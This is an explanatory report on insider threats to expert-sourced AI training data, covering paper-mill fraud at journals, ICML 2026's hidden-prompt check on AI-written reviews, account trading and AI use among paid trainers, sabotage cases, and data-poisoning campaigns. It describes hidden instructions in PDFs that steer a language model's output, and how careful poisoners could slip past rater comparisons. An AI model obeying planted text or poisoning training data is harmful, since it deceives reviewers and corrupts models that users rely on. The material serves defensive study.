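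Those 511 papers led to many more retractions. In 2023 Hindawi retracted over 8,000 papers, more than all publishers combined had retracted in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Paper mills had got their papers published through special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme, often run by guest editors. A journal that hands a whole issue to a guest editor gives one outsider control over dozens of editorial decisions. A data supplier would take a similar risk if it let one outside expert recruit and lead the team for a specialised project.

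The listed editor was not always the person who did the editing. A professor used a former student's identity and email account to edit special issues of two Hindawi journals, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds*. Hindawi later closed both journals, along with two others that it called "heavily compromised by paper mills". A disproportion test on those issues would have pointed to the student.

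In May 2024 Wiley announced that it was closing 19 more former Hindawi journals. It acknowledged that fraudulent papers had affected some of them, but attributed the closures to other factors, such as low submissions, according to UKSG (2024).

Oppenlaender (2026) calculated in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* that Hindawi had 11,486 retractions by February 2026, or 320 for every 10,000 papers. The rate for Elsevier, one of the largest publishers, was about 4. Hindawi's journals were surely worse than most, but fraud can't account for all of an eightyfold gap. Oppenlaender notes that a publisher's retractions also depend on how willing and able it is to act.

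### The network at Frontiers

Frontiers, another large publisher, prints the names of reviewers as well as editors. A reader recognised that a reviewer of one article had an undisclosed conflict of interest and told the publisher. Its staff then checked the authors' past submissions, publications and co-authors. In July 2025, Frontiers announced in *Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network (2025)* that it was retracting 122 articles from five journals. About 35 authors appeared to be colluding, and Frontiers linked the network to more than 4,000 articles at seven other publishers.

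Frontiers had published only about 3% of the articles it connected to the network. It has shown that the other 97% deserve a closer look, but not that they are fraudulent. If each publisher had examined only its own records, the pattern would have seemed far smaller. Data suppliers that draw on the same experts would have the same difficulty. Frontiers offered its methods and findings to the other publishers, and it belongs to a platform where publishers share this kind of information.

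Most of the 122 articles dated from 2022, when Frontiers did not check whether reviewers and editors had declared their conflicts of interest truthfully. It has since added such a check to its automated screening. Retraction Watch's *Frontiers to retract 122 articles, links thousands in other publishers’ journals* (2025) reports that, according to the retraction notices, the investigation could not determine whether all the authors, editors and reviewers knew of the misconduct. Like SAGE in 2014, Frontiers retracted the papers without establishing who was to blame for each one.

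### Papers that journals never retract

Richardson and colleagues combined several lists of papers that experts suspected of coming from paper mills. Journals had retracted only 8,589 of the 29,956 papers the team could trace, or 28.7%. Based on current trends, the team estimated that journals will ever retract only about one in four. This is lower than the current share because the number of suspected papers has been doubling every 1.5 years, while retractions double only every 3.3 years.

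The estimate is rough, because trends change and some of the suspected papers may be innocent. But it leaves out mill papers that nobody suspects, which experts think are the great majority, so the true share is probably lower. Other figures are similar. Journals had retracted 34.1% of 2,213 papers that shared images, even though a shared image means at least some of the work did not happen as described. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, a 2023 study of more than 17,000 papers reported on PubPeer found that journals had corrected only 21.5% of them.

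A more recent case shows how little two searches can overlap. By August 2026, the *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* had retracted more than 100 articles from special issues for manipulated peer review. One critic had reported 352 of the journal's articles, but only one was among those retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* (2026). The journal had retracted 11 others on his list for different reasons. The critic and the publisher may have been looking for different faults, but if both were right about most of their papers, each had missed many faulty articles.

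### Named editors were not deterred

The editors at PLOS One and Hindawi, like the reviewers at Frontiers, knew that their names would appear on every paper they approved. Printing the names made the fraud traceable but did not prevent it. It may have discouraged some people, but nobody has compared these publishers with similar ones that keep names private. The PLOS One cluster was active for about three years, even though anyone could have downloaded the records showing that its members handled one another's papers.

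Editors who passed fraudulent papers had little reason to worry while nobody was counting how many each had accepted. A single accepted paper reveals almost nothing about its editor, and most bad papers are never retracted. Richardson (2025), in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, argues that journals punish cheating far too rarely to deter it much. Brokers also switch journals when one becomes unusable. The Academic Research and Development Association, an Indian business that guarantees publication for a fee, listed 14 journals on its website in 2018 and 86 in 2024. When a major index dropped some of these journals, the business replaced them with others. It quoted prices of $250 to $500 a paper.

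PLOS One banned the five editors whom Nature named, but as editors they had only a volunteer position to lose. Farooq had also been on the boards of journals at two other publishers, and he says he resigned from those.

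## The hidden-text check on reviewers at ICML 2026

PLOS One and Hindawi found their worst editors by following up suspicions, so those cases can't show how many experts break rules when nobody suspects them. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) came closer to measuring this in 2026. It ran a planted check, which is an item or hidden mark that an organiser inserts to reveal rule-breaking, on reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The check gives a rate at which qualified people break an explicit promise. The reviewers it caught had broken the rule individually, with no sign that they coordinated or wanted to favour particular papers, so this was not fraud of the kind found at the journals.

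### The promise and the check

ICML banned reviewers from using AI in 2025. When its organisers surveyed past reviewers about the 2026 rules, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use AI (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). The organisers therefore offered two rules. One prohibited any use of a language model. The other let reviewers use one to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the no-AI rule for their papers if they were willing to review under it themselves.

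Most reviewers under the no-AI rule had asked for it or said they would accept either rule. The exceptions were a few hundred late recruits and the reviewers of position papers, who had no choice. Each time they submitted a review on the main form, reviewers had to confirm that they had "strictly followed" their assigned rule, so a reviewer who broke it usually made a false statement as well. The form warned that a breach could lead to the rejection of the reviewer's own papers (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

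The organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF for any language model to include both phrases in its review. A person would not normally see the instruction, but a chatbot given the PDF would process it. If a reviewer uploaded the paper and pasted the chatbot's answer into the form, the review would probably contain both phrases. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was commenting on it.

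### 506 reviewers and 497 rejected papers

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the check found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the no-AI rule. The organisers deleted those reviews. The check flagged more than half of the reviews by each of 51 reviewers, and the organisers deleted all of their work and removed them from the pool.

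The organisers also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Each paper needed a "reciprocal reviewer", one of its authors nominated to review other people's work, and the organisers rejected the paper if that person had broken the no-AI rule. The original post mistakenly attributed the 497 papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers. The organisers corrected this on 26 March, explaining that 506 people were caught but only 398 of them were reciprocal reviewers for the rejected papers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

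The post describes the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed some use of AI. Kim and colleagues give the figures needed to calculate rates for only the reviewers under the no-AI rule. ICML had 17,886 reviewers, and 63.0% of them, or about 11,300, worked under that rule. The check caught about 4.5% of these reviewers and flagged 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews they wrote.

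Most of the 506 reviewers were caught in only one or two reviews. They averaged 1.6 flagged reviews each, while a typical reviewer under the no-AI rule wrote between four and five. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden text more than 80% of the time. At 80%, someone who pasted five chatbot reviews would have at least three flagged about 94% of the time, yet only a tenth of the 506 were flagged in more than half of their reviews. Most of them probably used a chatbot for only some papers, or edited its text more heavily for some than for others. If the organisers had checked one randomly chosen review from each person, they would have caught only about a third of the 506.

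### How random phrases limit false accusations

Ordinary AI detectors judge the style of a text, so a reviewer who naturally writes like a chatbot risks a false accusation with every review. ICML adapted a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) that is designed to avoid this problem. The organisers draw the hidden phrases at random, regardless of who will review the paper or how that person writes. An honest reviewer could match them only by chance, and the organisers can calculate the probability of that happening.

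The dictionary's 170,000 phrases form about 14.45 billion different pairs. An honest review that happens to contain m phrases from the dictionary contains m(m − 1)/2 of those pairs, so

chance of a false match = [m(m − 1)/2] / 14.45 billion

Suppose every honest review contains eight of the phrases. That makes 28 pairs, and the chance of a false match is about 1 in 516 million. A conference also needs to know the chance of accusing even one innocent person across all its reviews, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. It can't be higher than the sum of the individual chances:

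53,000 × 28 / 14.45 billion ≈ 0.0001

This is 1 in 10,000. Eight is only an illustrative number, but the result matches the family-wise error rate that Agarwal and colleagues reported for the real reviews.

The calculation needs more care when there are fewer possible marks. One mark that Rao and colleagues tested was an invented citation, made from a random surname and year, with 109,989 possibilities. The usual safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk equally among all the reviews. If a conference has 10,022 reviews and accepts a 5% risk of any false accusation, each review's share is about 1 in 200,000. But the chance that a review matches the citation by luck is 1 in 109,989, which is above that limit, so the conference could never flag anybody.

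Rao and colleagues instead add up each review's actual chance of a coincidental match. Most honest reviews contain none of the possible citations, so they add nothing to the risk. In 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, written before ChatGPT existed, the possible citations appeared only about 320 times. The chance of even one false accusation was therefore at most 320/109,989, or 0.3%. If the total is too high, the method sets aside the reviews or marks that cause the most coincidences. It does this before anyone looks at which mark belongs to which paper, so that the choice stays independent of the random draw.

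The team tested this by adding 100 marked AI reviews to the ICLR 2021 set. With the accepted risk set at 1%, the method caught all 100 and flagged none of the others. It did equally well on 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. Rare technical terms made much worse marks. The average honest review in the 2021 set contained between four and five of the 1,000 terms on the team's list, and a randomly drawn term appeared in 0.4% of reviews. Without further safeguards, a check based on such a term would have wrongly flagged about 40 of the 10,022 reviews.

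These calculations cover only the chance that a match is a coincidence. A match is very strong evidence that a language model was given the paper and produced some of the review, but it can't show who used the model. The result would look the same whether the reviewer had used a chatbot personally or had quietly passed the work to a student who used one.

### Why 4.5% is a minimum

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the check may have caught only "the most egregious and careless uses", where someone uploads the PDF and copies the answer straight into the form. They also say that the check was easy to avoid once people knew about it, and people knew for almost the whole review period. One reviewer under the no-AI rule found the hidden text in every assigned paper and described it on Reddit. The 506 reviewers who were caught had therefore missed or ignored a public warning.

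In July 2026 Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey that excluded everyone already caught. Of the 732 respondents who said they had worked under the no-AI rule, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. If they were typical of the reviewers who weren't caught, about 26% of all reviewers under the rule broke it, and the check caught roughly one in six of those who did. Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered the survey, and people with awards for good reviewing were overrepresented, but correcting for the awards raised the admission rate only to 23.3%.

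The team also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, which classified only about half of the reviews written under the no-AI rule as entirely human. This is weaker evidence, because such detectors make mistakes and the rule allowed spelling and grammar checkers, some of which may now use language models. The survey is probably more reliable, and it suggests that around a quarter of reviewers broke their promise in some way.

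Many of these breaches were probably mild. Across both rules, reviewers who used AI mostly did so to polish their own writing or understand the paper. Those who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload or were unsure where the limit was. The no-AI rule evidently changed what some reviewers did, though many still broke it. The organisers randomly assigned one of the two rules to some of the reviewers who would accept either, and Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human under the no-AI rule and 35.4% under the permissive one.

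Several of the conference's organisers co-wrote the survey paper, including Nihar Shah, who helped to design the check and oversaw research integrity at ICML. Nobody independent has evaluated the check. But the organisers had little reason to publish a survey suggesting that the check missed most of the violations, which makes that finding more credible.

### Objections to the trap and the penalties

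Honest reviewers who find the hidden text can wrongly blame a paper's authors for it. When NeurIPS used a similar check later in 2026, the computer scientist Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. The ICML reviewer who posted on Reddit had almost reported an author for the same reason. The NeurIPS organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but this doesn't protect authors whose reviewers never ask the organisers about it.

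Auer also objected on principle, writing that a trap that "presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". ICML's organisers argued instead that a conference must act against broken agreements to protect trust. Shah told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support", but he gave no figures. Some respondents to the ICML survey praised the check but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it. The check probably will become obsolete, but that doesn't undermine the results from 2026.

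Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review. She had seen the same prompt in all four NeurIPS papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same, the NeurIPS check lacked the main protection of the ICML method. The Transmitter gives "The claims of the paper" as one of the phrases, and an honest reviewer who likes that expression could match it repeatedly.

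The conference also seemed to be using a trick that it forbids authors to use. In a 2025 statement that Willison (2025) quotes, ICML said that hiding a prompt is misconduct when the purpose is to obtain a favourable review but acceptable when it is to detect AI use.

The penalties are harder to defend. When ICML rejected a paper because its reciprocal reviewer had broken the rule, it also penalised the co-authors, whatever the paper's merit and whether or not they knew about the breach. The organisers reply that reviewers had agreed to the rule and that ICML's published policy warned of this penalty. The authors had also nominated the reviewer, so the threat gave them a reason to pick someone reliable, but they had no practical way to supervise that person's reviews. A data supplier that withheld pay from a whole team because one member had cheated would be punishing people for something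 they couldn't control.

One critic predicted that the penalties would "only demotivate all the reviewers" and push them away from no-AI rules, according to Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, a digest of a report in Nature. Kim and colleagues compared papers that the organisers had randomly assigned to the two rules. The conference accepted 27.0% of those under the no-AI rule and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical. There is therefore little evidence that AI use changed which papers got in, so the best argument for enforcement is that authors had been promised human reviewers.

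### Promises from data contributors

A data supplier can ask contributors to declare that they wrote an example themselves, or that they don't know the person reviewing it. ICML's results suggest that the supplier shouldn't rely on such declarations where one false statement would defeat a safeguard. If 4.5% of people break a promise, a team of 20 has a 60% chance of including at least one who does. If a quarter do, the chance is above 99%.

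These rates, like the frequency of fraud in journals, don't indicate how many contributors would poison a dataset. They may also differ from how often paid experts break a promise, since ICML's reviewers were unpaid and over a third of the survey's respondents did not yet have a doctorate. Paid contributors have an income to lose, but they can also earn more by working faster, and many have also broken rules against AI use.

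A supplier could hide similar instructions in the material it sends to contributors. It would then need to remove every answer containing the planted phrases to keep them out of the model's training data. The check would find people who paste in a chatbot's work, including some whose accounts deserve a closer look for other reasons, but it would miss a poisoner who wrote each example by hand.

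## Paid AI trainers: unqualified workers, traded accounts and banned AI use

Paid contributors, unlike ICML's unpaid reviewers, risk losing income if they break the rules. The data-supply industry's record suggests that people break them anyway, though most of the evidence comes from leaked documents and anonymous workers.

### Spam on an expert project for Google

From March 2023 to April 2024, Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts to help train Google's AI. Bulba was a code name for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The work often required an advanced degree. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents showing that contributors had flooded the programme with what Scale called spam, including gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT.

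A former manager who reviewed and approved contributors' work at Remotasks, one of Scale's platforms, told Inc. that clients asked for people with particular degrees but that nobody verified the degrees. Scale's staff once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, where they spammed every task. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes a passage in which a former contributor said there had been "no authentication at the beginning". Many spammers still got paid, and some whom Scale had removed came back by disguising their location.

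Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that Scale's safeguards caught and removed spam before customers received any data. Scale could have removed the spam even if it paid the spammers, but Osborne's account is harder to reconcile with the manager's claim that there weren't enough people to track them down. Former workers may have a grudge, but the documents support their main claim that Scale had a serious spam problem. How much of the spam reached Google is unknown.

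Even a perfect spam filter would not have stopped a careful poisoner. If the manager is right about the degrees, the poisoner would not have needed any qualifications either.

Scale's countermeasures were crude. It advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector, and instructed staff in memos to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Banning a whole country shuts out its honest experts and gives anyone there who still wants the work a reason to use an account registered elsewhere.

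### The trade in verified accounts

People buy and sell such accounts. Outlier, another Scale platform, pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Canada or Spain can earn far more than one registered in India. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts. Most of the offers were for Outlier accounts, but some were for CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific.

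One seller asked $70 for an Outlier account that he said paid $35 an hour. The reporters paid him, plus $30 for software he said they would need, but gave up when he demanded another $50. They never received the account. Another man offered access to an Indian account for $25. Other accounts were for rent. When the reporters posed as a Romanian account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work, six people from Kenya replied. One of them said the owner of a Canadian account was already giving him 50%.

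The reporters also tested how accounts are created. A man with a Kenyan phone number began to register one in the name of their Spanish alias, but they stopped when Outlier's system texted them a request for photo identification. The man claimed to get ten such accounts ready for work each day. Another contact, who said he ran a team covering maths, physics and chemistry, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If that is true, Outlier's checks do catch people, but one person had managed to collect 40 accounts first.

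Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it. The number of groups shows strong demand but not how many working accounts are sold, since some sellers take the money and deliver nothing.

The leading companies ban account resale and say they have safeguards against it. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier didn't answer directly. Its spokesperson said every contributor must pass identity verification before starting, and that the company monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters the company had begun banning many more people.

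Verification before the work starts can't settle the question AlgorithmWatch asked. A supplier checks the applicant against the credential once, or once per project, and then identifies the contributor by a login, which can change hands. If a doctor rents out an account, the supplier records a licensed doctor as answering the warfarin question, whoever typed the answer. Later safeguards then rely on the wrong person. A rule against reviewing one's colleagues would exclude the doctor's colleagues rather than the renter's. A disproportion test would treat everyone who had used the account as one contributor. Somebody with two accounts could approve their own examples, as the impostors in peer review did.

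Repeating the identity check helps against a stolen or sold account, but less against a rented one, because the owner is still available, gets a share of the wages and can take the selfie whenever the supplier asks. A better test would be a short, unannounced call in which contributors explain one of their own recent examples. This would be easy for an honest expert but hard for an account owner who had never seen the example. Calls take staff time and would annoy people, so a supplier might reserve them for those who approve other people's work.

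If each account were limited to 50 examples, a poisoner would need five accounts, which would cost $350 at a published price of $70 each. That is low enough to worry a defender, but the accounts that matter most probably cost more. The sellers AlgorithmWatch met offered maths and science accounts, and none is reported to have offered the account of a licensed doctor or lawyer.

Criminals may also be able to obtain what they need to impersonate an expert convincingly. In March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. The data allegedly included experts' personal details and recordings of their video interviews, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. An impostor could use such recordings to imitate a real expert's face and voice, which makes a video check less reliable on its own.

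Most people who use someone else's account presumably just want better-paid work. The Kenyan with the Canadian account told the reporters that accounts stay open if the work is good. Many skilled workers in Kenya lost their legitimate access when Remotasks left the country in March 2024, and the reporters suggest this is why so many of their contacts were Kenyan. If a supplier admitted people based on tested skill, wherever they lived, fewer honest people would buy accounts from others, and the remaining buyers would deserve more suspicion.

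### Dismissals for using AI on OpenAI projects

Contributors who don't pass their work to another person may still use AI to do it. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. Such projects can each have more than 10,000 contractors, who rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers and are forbidden to use AI. Two of the three interviewed said that people had lost their jobs for using it, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught".

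Another person admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes experts from a project once it confirms they used AI. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026). The report gives no number or rate of dismissals, only the word "tons".

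The documents include guidance for reviewers who check for AI use. Reviewers must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because "they are not reliable", and must not use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. They should judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. Signs to look for include repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast completion. Reviewers must not tell contributors why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

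The ban on detectors is sensible if the alternative is to act on a single result. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human answers, and its errors are independent. A contractor who submits 100 honest answers then has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, and on a project with 10,000 such contractors, more than 6,000 would be falsely flagged. Requiring several flags would help, but a detector may still repeatedly flag the same people for their natural style. The ban also keeps contractors from pasting users' private conversations into outside software.

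Human judgement has the same weakness. A reviewer who looks for dashes and repeated words will also keep suspecting the same honest writers, and the guidance doesn't include an error rate for reviewers. One contractor said that people post examples in Slack channels and ask "Is this AI?", and that the answer is usually yes. Agreement among colleagues who have learned the same clues is poor evidence that they are right. The supplier should probably measure reviewers' accuracy before anyone loses a job because of their judgement. It could do this by mixing in examples that it knows were written by a human or a machine.

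Reviewers can follow the advice to judge the overall pattern only if they can see a contributor's past work, which they can't when they receive one item at a time from a large pool.

Keeping the clues secret is useful, but becomes less so over time. Anyone could guess the signs on the list, and the documents have now leaked. If contributors can read the Slack channels, they can also learn what arouses suspicion there. Secrecy harms honest people, who can't answer an accusation when nobody will explain it. A fairer policy would keep the clues from contributors but record them for a second person to check, and would let the accused do a short supervised task before the supplier decided. Hidden marks like those ICML used would be better still, because the supplier could show the person it dismissed definite evidence.

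The policy does little to stop a poisoner who writes by hand. In its statement, Mercor mentions removing the person but not rechecking the work it had already accepted.

### Grievances among AI trainers

Resentment is common in this work. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, five current and former Scale contractors described pay cuts, long unpaid training for new projects and less available work. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes unpredictable schedules and private WhatsApp groups where workers learn to get round the rules, for instance by keeping spare accounts. This is cheating, but it also protects workers from losing their income overnight if they lose an account.

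Many trainers also believe that the AI they train will take their jobs. "We all were aware that we were basically training AI to replace us," said a contractor quoted in Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026). According to Slashdot's summary of a Wired report, internal papers suggested that GlobalLogic, which employed people to rate answers from Google's AI, was using their ratings to build an automatic replacement for them. Two workers filed complaints with the US labour board, alleging that the company had fired them for raising pay transparency or speaking up for colleagues. Deccan Herald reported that more than 200 of Google's contract workers lost their jobs without warning.

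These workers complained, tried to unionise or left, and there is no sign that they damaged any data. Paying people for their training time and warning them before a project ends would still reduce the motive for sabotage, and both are worth doing for other reasons.

### One anonymous saboteur and no confirmed case

Cox did find one person who admitted to sabotage, a fourth contractor who had trained models for various AI companies. The contractor said they either chose between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

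If the story is true, this was data poisoning by a paid insider, but nobody has confirmed it. The report doesn't name the companies or say whether the contractor had any professional credential. The contractor is probably right that the effect was small, because one rater among 200 supplies about 0.5% of the gradings, a tenth of the share that poisoning required in the older experiments on preference data.

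Such crude sabotage should also be easy to catch where several people grade the same answers. Two physicians in *ClinAlign* agreed on about 70% of examples, or 35 out of 50. Someone who judged as well as they did but always chose the worse answer would agree with a colleague on only about 15 out of 50, and someone choosing at random would agree on about 25. But a careful poisoner who reversed one choice in 50 would still agree about 69% of the time, and comparing raters would not reveal it.

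There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a paid expert deliberately poisoning training data. How much comfort this offers depends on how likely a case would be to become public. If N cases have occurred and each independently has a probability d of becoming public, then

chance of no public case = (1 − d)^N

If there had been 20 cases, each with a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance that the public would have heard of none is about 1%. If each had only a 2% chance, that figure rises to 67%.

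The lower figure seems more realistic. Someone must first notice the bad examples, which is unlikely for a backdoor, and then recognise them as deliberate, even though error and low effort are far more common causes. A supplier that sees only poor work will probably just dismiss the contributor. A supplier that suspects sabotage could lose customers by announcing it, and its contractors risk their jobs if they talk to reporters.

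The lack of known cases is still some evidence against frequent, crude poisoning, but almost none against a few careful backdoors. Reporters have obtained internal documents about spam and AI use, so they would probably have heard about large-scale sabotage that a supplier had noticed.

### Engineers who sabotaged their employers

Confirmed sabotage has come from staff with access to the computers. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with model training. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that the company made the dismissal public only in October, after rumours had spread online. The company said the rumours exaggerated the damage, and Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training* reports that it denied any effect on its commercial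 operations or large language models.

According to an internal ByteDance notice quoted by 凤凰网 in July 2026, Tian wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack his team's training runs because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan. A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to a ruling seen by Bloomberg and relayed in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance has appealed.

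On a podcast in October 2026, Tian said he had used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, because that intern had been stopping other people's jobs. DoNews's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026) reports that he admitted doing wrong but rejected the word "poisoning". Former colleagues then circulated a document alleging that he had disrupted two projects for four months. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) found that two of the three people who signed it were joint first authors on one of the projects, which gives the document some credibility.

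More than two years later, estimates of how long it lasted still range from ten days to four months, although everything happened on one company's own machines. Tian has a point about the word, since what he admits to interrupted training and did not change what a model learned. The case matters for expert data because screening for ability or for links to a hostile group would not have stopped him. He was a gifted researcher whose paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS that December, and by his own account he acted over an office quarrel.

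In another case, a Beijing engineer identified only as Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison for deleting another department's AI models and training data. Legal Daily's *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审* (2026) calls it the city's first criminal case over damage to AI models. Wang's employer had announced three times that his department no longer had permission to use the servers, but his old login still worked in September 2024. He started the deletion and went home, and it ran for more than 17 hours and affected 89 terabytes before operations staff traced it to his computer.

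Wang said it was an accident. Prosecutors found messages showing that he had been using the company's computers to train models for an outsider, and argued that he wanted to free up space. Staff recovered most of the data in about 20 days. They noticed the loss because an entire department could no longer work, which would not have happened if somebody had used the same forgotten login to alter a few hundred examples.

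### Campaigns to spoil training data in 2026

Some people in the industry have reportedly begun to attack AI on principle. Poison Fountain, a campaign that started in January 2026, asks website owners to plant links to faulty computer code for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) cites an anonymous source who told The Register that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. On its website, the campaign calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and declares its intention to damage it.

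A Reddit community for data poisoning, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a false post directly from the web, so the incident doesn't show that anyone corrupted a model's training.

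Both campaigns target text that AI companies collect from public websites, where no credential or account is needed. There is no report that a member of Poison Fountain has tampered with data at work. But if the source is right about who the group's members are, some people with legitimate access to AI companies openly want to harm the models, and better pay would not change their minds.

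## Whether records of who did what deter insiders

A supplier may still be able to deter insiders it can't win over by keeping a provenance log, a record of who created, changed and approved each training example, and when. An insider who expects the supplier to trace the damage might decide not to try. Editors at PLOS One approved fraudulent papers even though they were named, but the journal had no anonymous period for comparison. Figure skating had one, because the sport published each judge's marks, hid the judges' names for more than a decade and then published them again.

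### Anonymous marks in figure skating

After the pairs event at the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said that her federation had pressed her to vote for the Russian skaters in exchange for help for a French couple in ice dance. She later withdrew the statement. The International Skating Union (ISU) suspended her and the head of the French federation for three years, then rebuilt its judging system. Among other changes, it stopped revealing which judge had given which mark.

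There was a serious argument that secrecy would make it harder for judges to trade votes. If neither judge can see the other's marks, either can promise a vote and quietly break the promise. A secret ballot lets people who sell their votes cheat the buyer in the same way. The ISU also believed that secrecy would protect judges from pressure by their own federations, according to BuzzFeed News' 2018 investigation *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries*.

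But secrecy also stops outsiders from spotting a judge who favours athletes from their own country. The economist Eric Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, describes how he tried to find out which effect was larger.

When marks carry names, national bias is easy to measure. For each performance, researchers take one judge's mark and subtract the average of the other judges' marks. They then compare that gap for the judge's compatriots with the gap for everyone else:

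national bias = mean gap for compatriots − mean gap for other skaters

Subtracting the second term corrects for judges who are generous to everybody. Braeunig (2025) warns in *National bias in international sports judging*, a review of 68 works, that studies without this correction can be badly wrong.

Once the marks were anonymous, nobody outside the ISU could tell which mark came from a judge from the skater's own country, so Zitzewitz compared how skaters did with and without such a judge on the panel. The difference combines that judge's own favouritism with any favours the judge arranged from colleagues. His data covered 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002, when judges were still named, and 23 from 2002 to 2004, according to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*.

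The bias grew by about 20% after the change, which counts against the ISU's theory. This doesn't establish that secrecy caused the increase, because in the same reform the ISU also enlarged the panels, tried to make scoring more objective and began randomly dropping the scores of three of the 12 judges. In an academic paper on the reform, Zitzewitz also calls the increase slight. The safer conclusion is that hiding the names did not reduce favouritism, which is roughly what Braeunig concludes about anonymous scoring in general.

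Zitzewitz also found signs of vote trading. A skater with a compatriot on the panel got higher marks from that judge and from the other judges, who accounted for most of the benefit. Conformity might explain some of this, since judges dislike standing out from their colleagues, but it can't explain why skaters also did better when a compatriot sat on the panel of a different event. Vote trading could produce that pattern, because a judge in ice dance can repay a favour from the pairs event, much as the French judge had described.

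### Ski jumping and the choice of judges

Ski-jumping judges favour their compatriots as well. The important difference is who appoints them. Ski jumping's international federation chose the judges for the Olympics, and Zitzewitz found that it picked the least biased. In skating, each national federation chose its own, and the federations picked the most biased. Both sports had public marks before 2002, so a history of bias was equally visible in each, but it could hurt a judge's chances of an Olympic appointment in ski jumping and improve them in skating.

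At minor competitions, ski jumping judges showed less bias, apparently to protect their chances of judging at the Olympics, while skating judges showed more, perhaps because their federations wanted loyal judges.

Ski-jumping judges who restrain their bias to earn an Olympic place have less reason to do so once they have it, and their bias was larger at the contests that mattered most. A poisoner could likewise do honest work on minor projects for months and start poisoning data only after being admitted to an important one, so a clean record up to that point would be poor evidence of safety.

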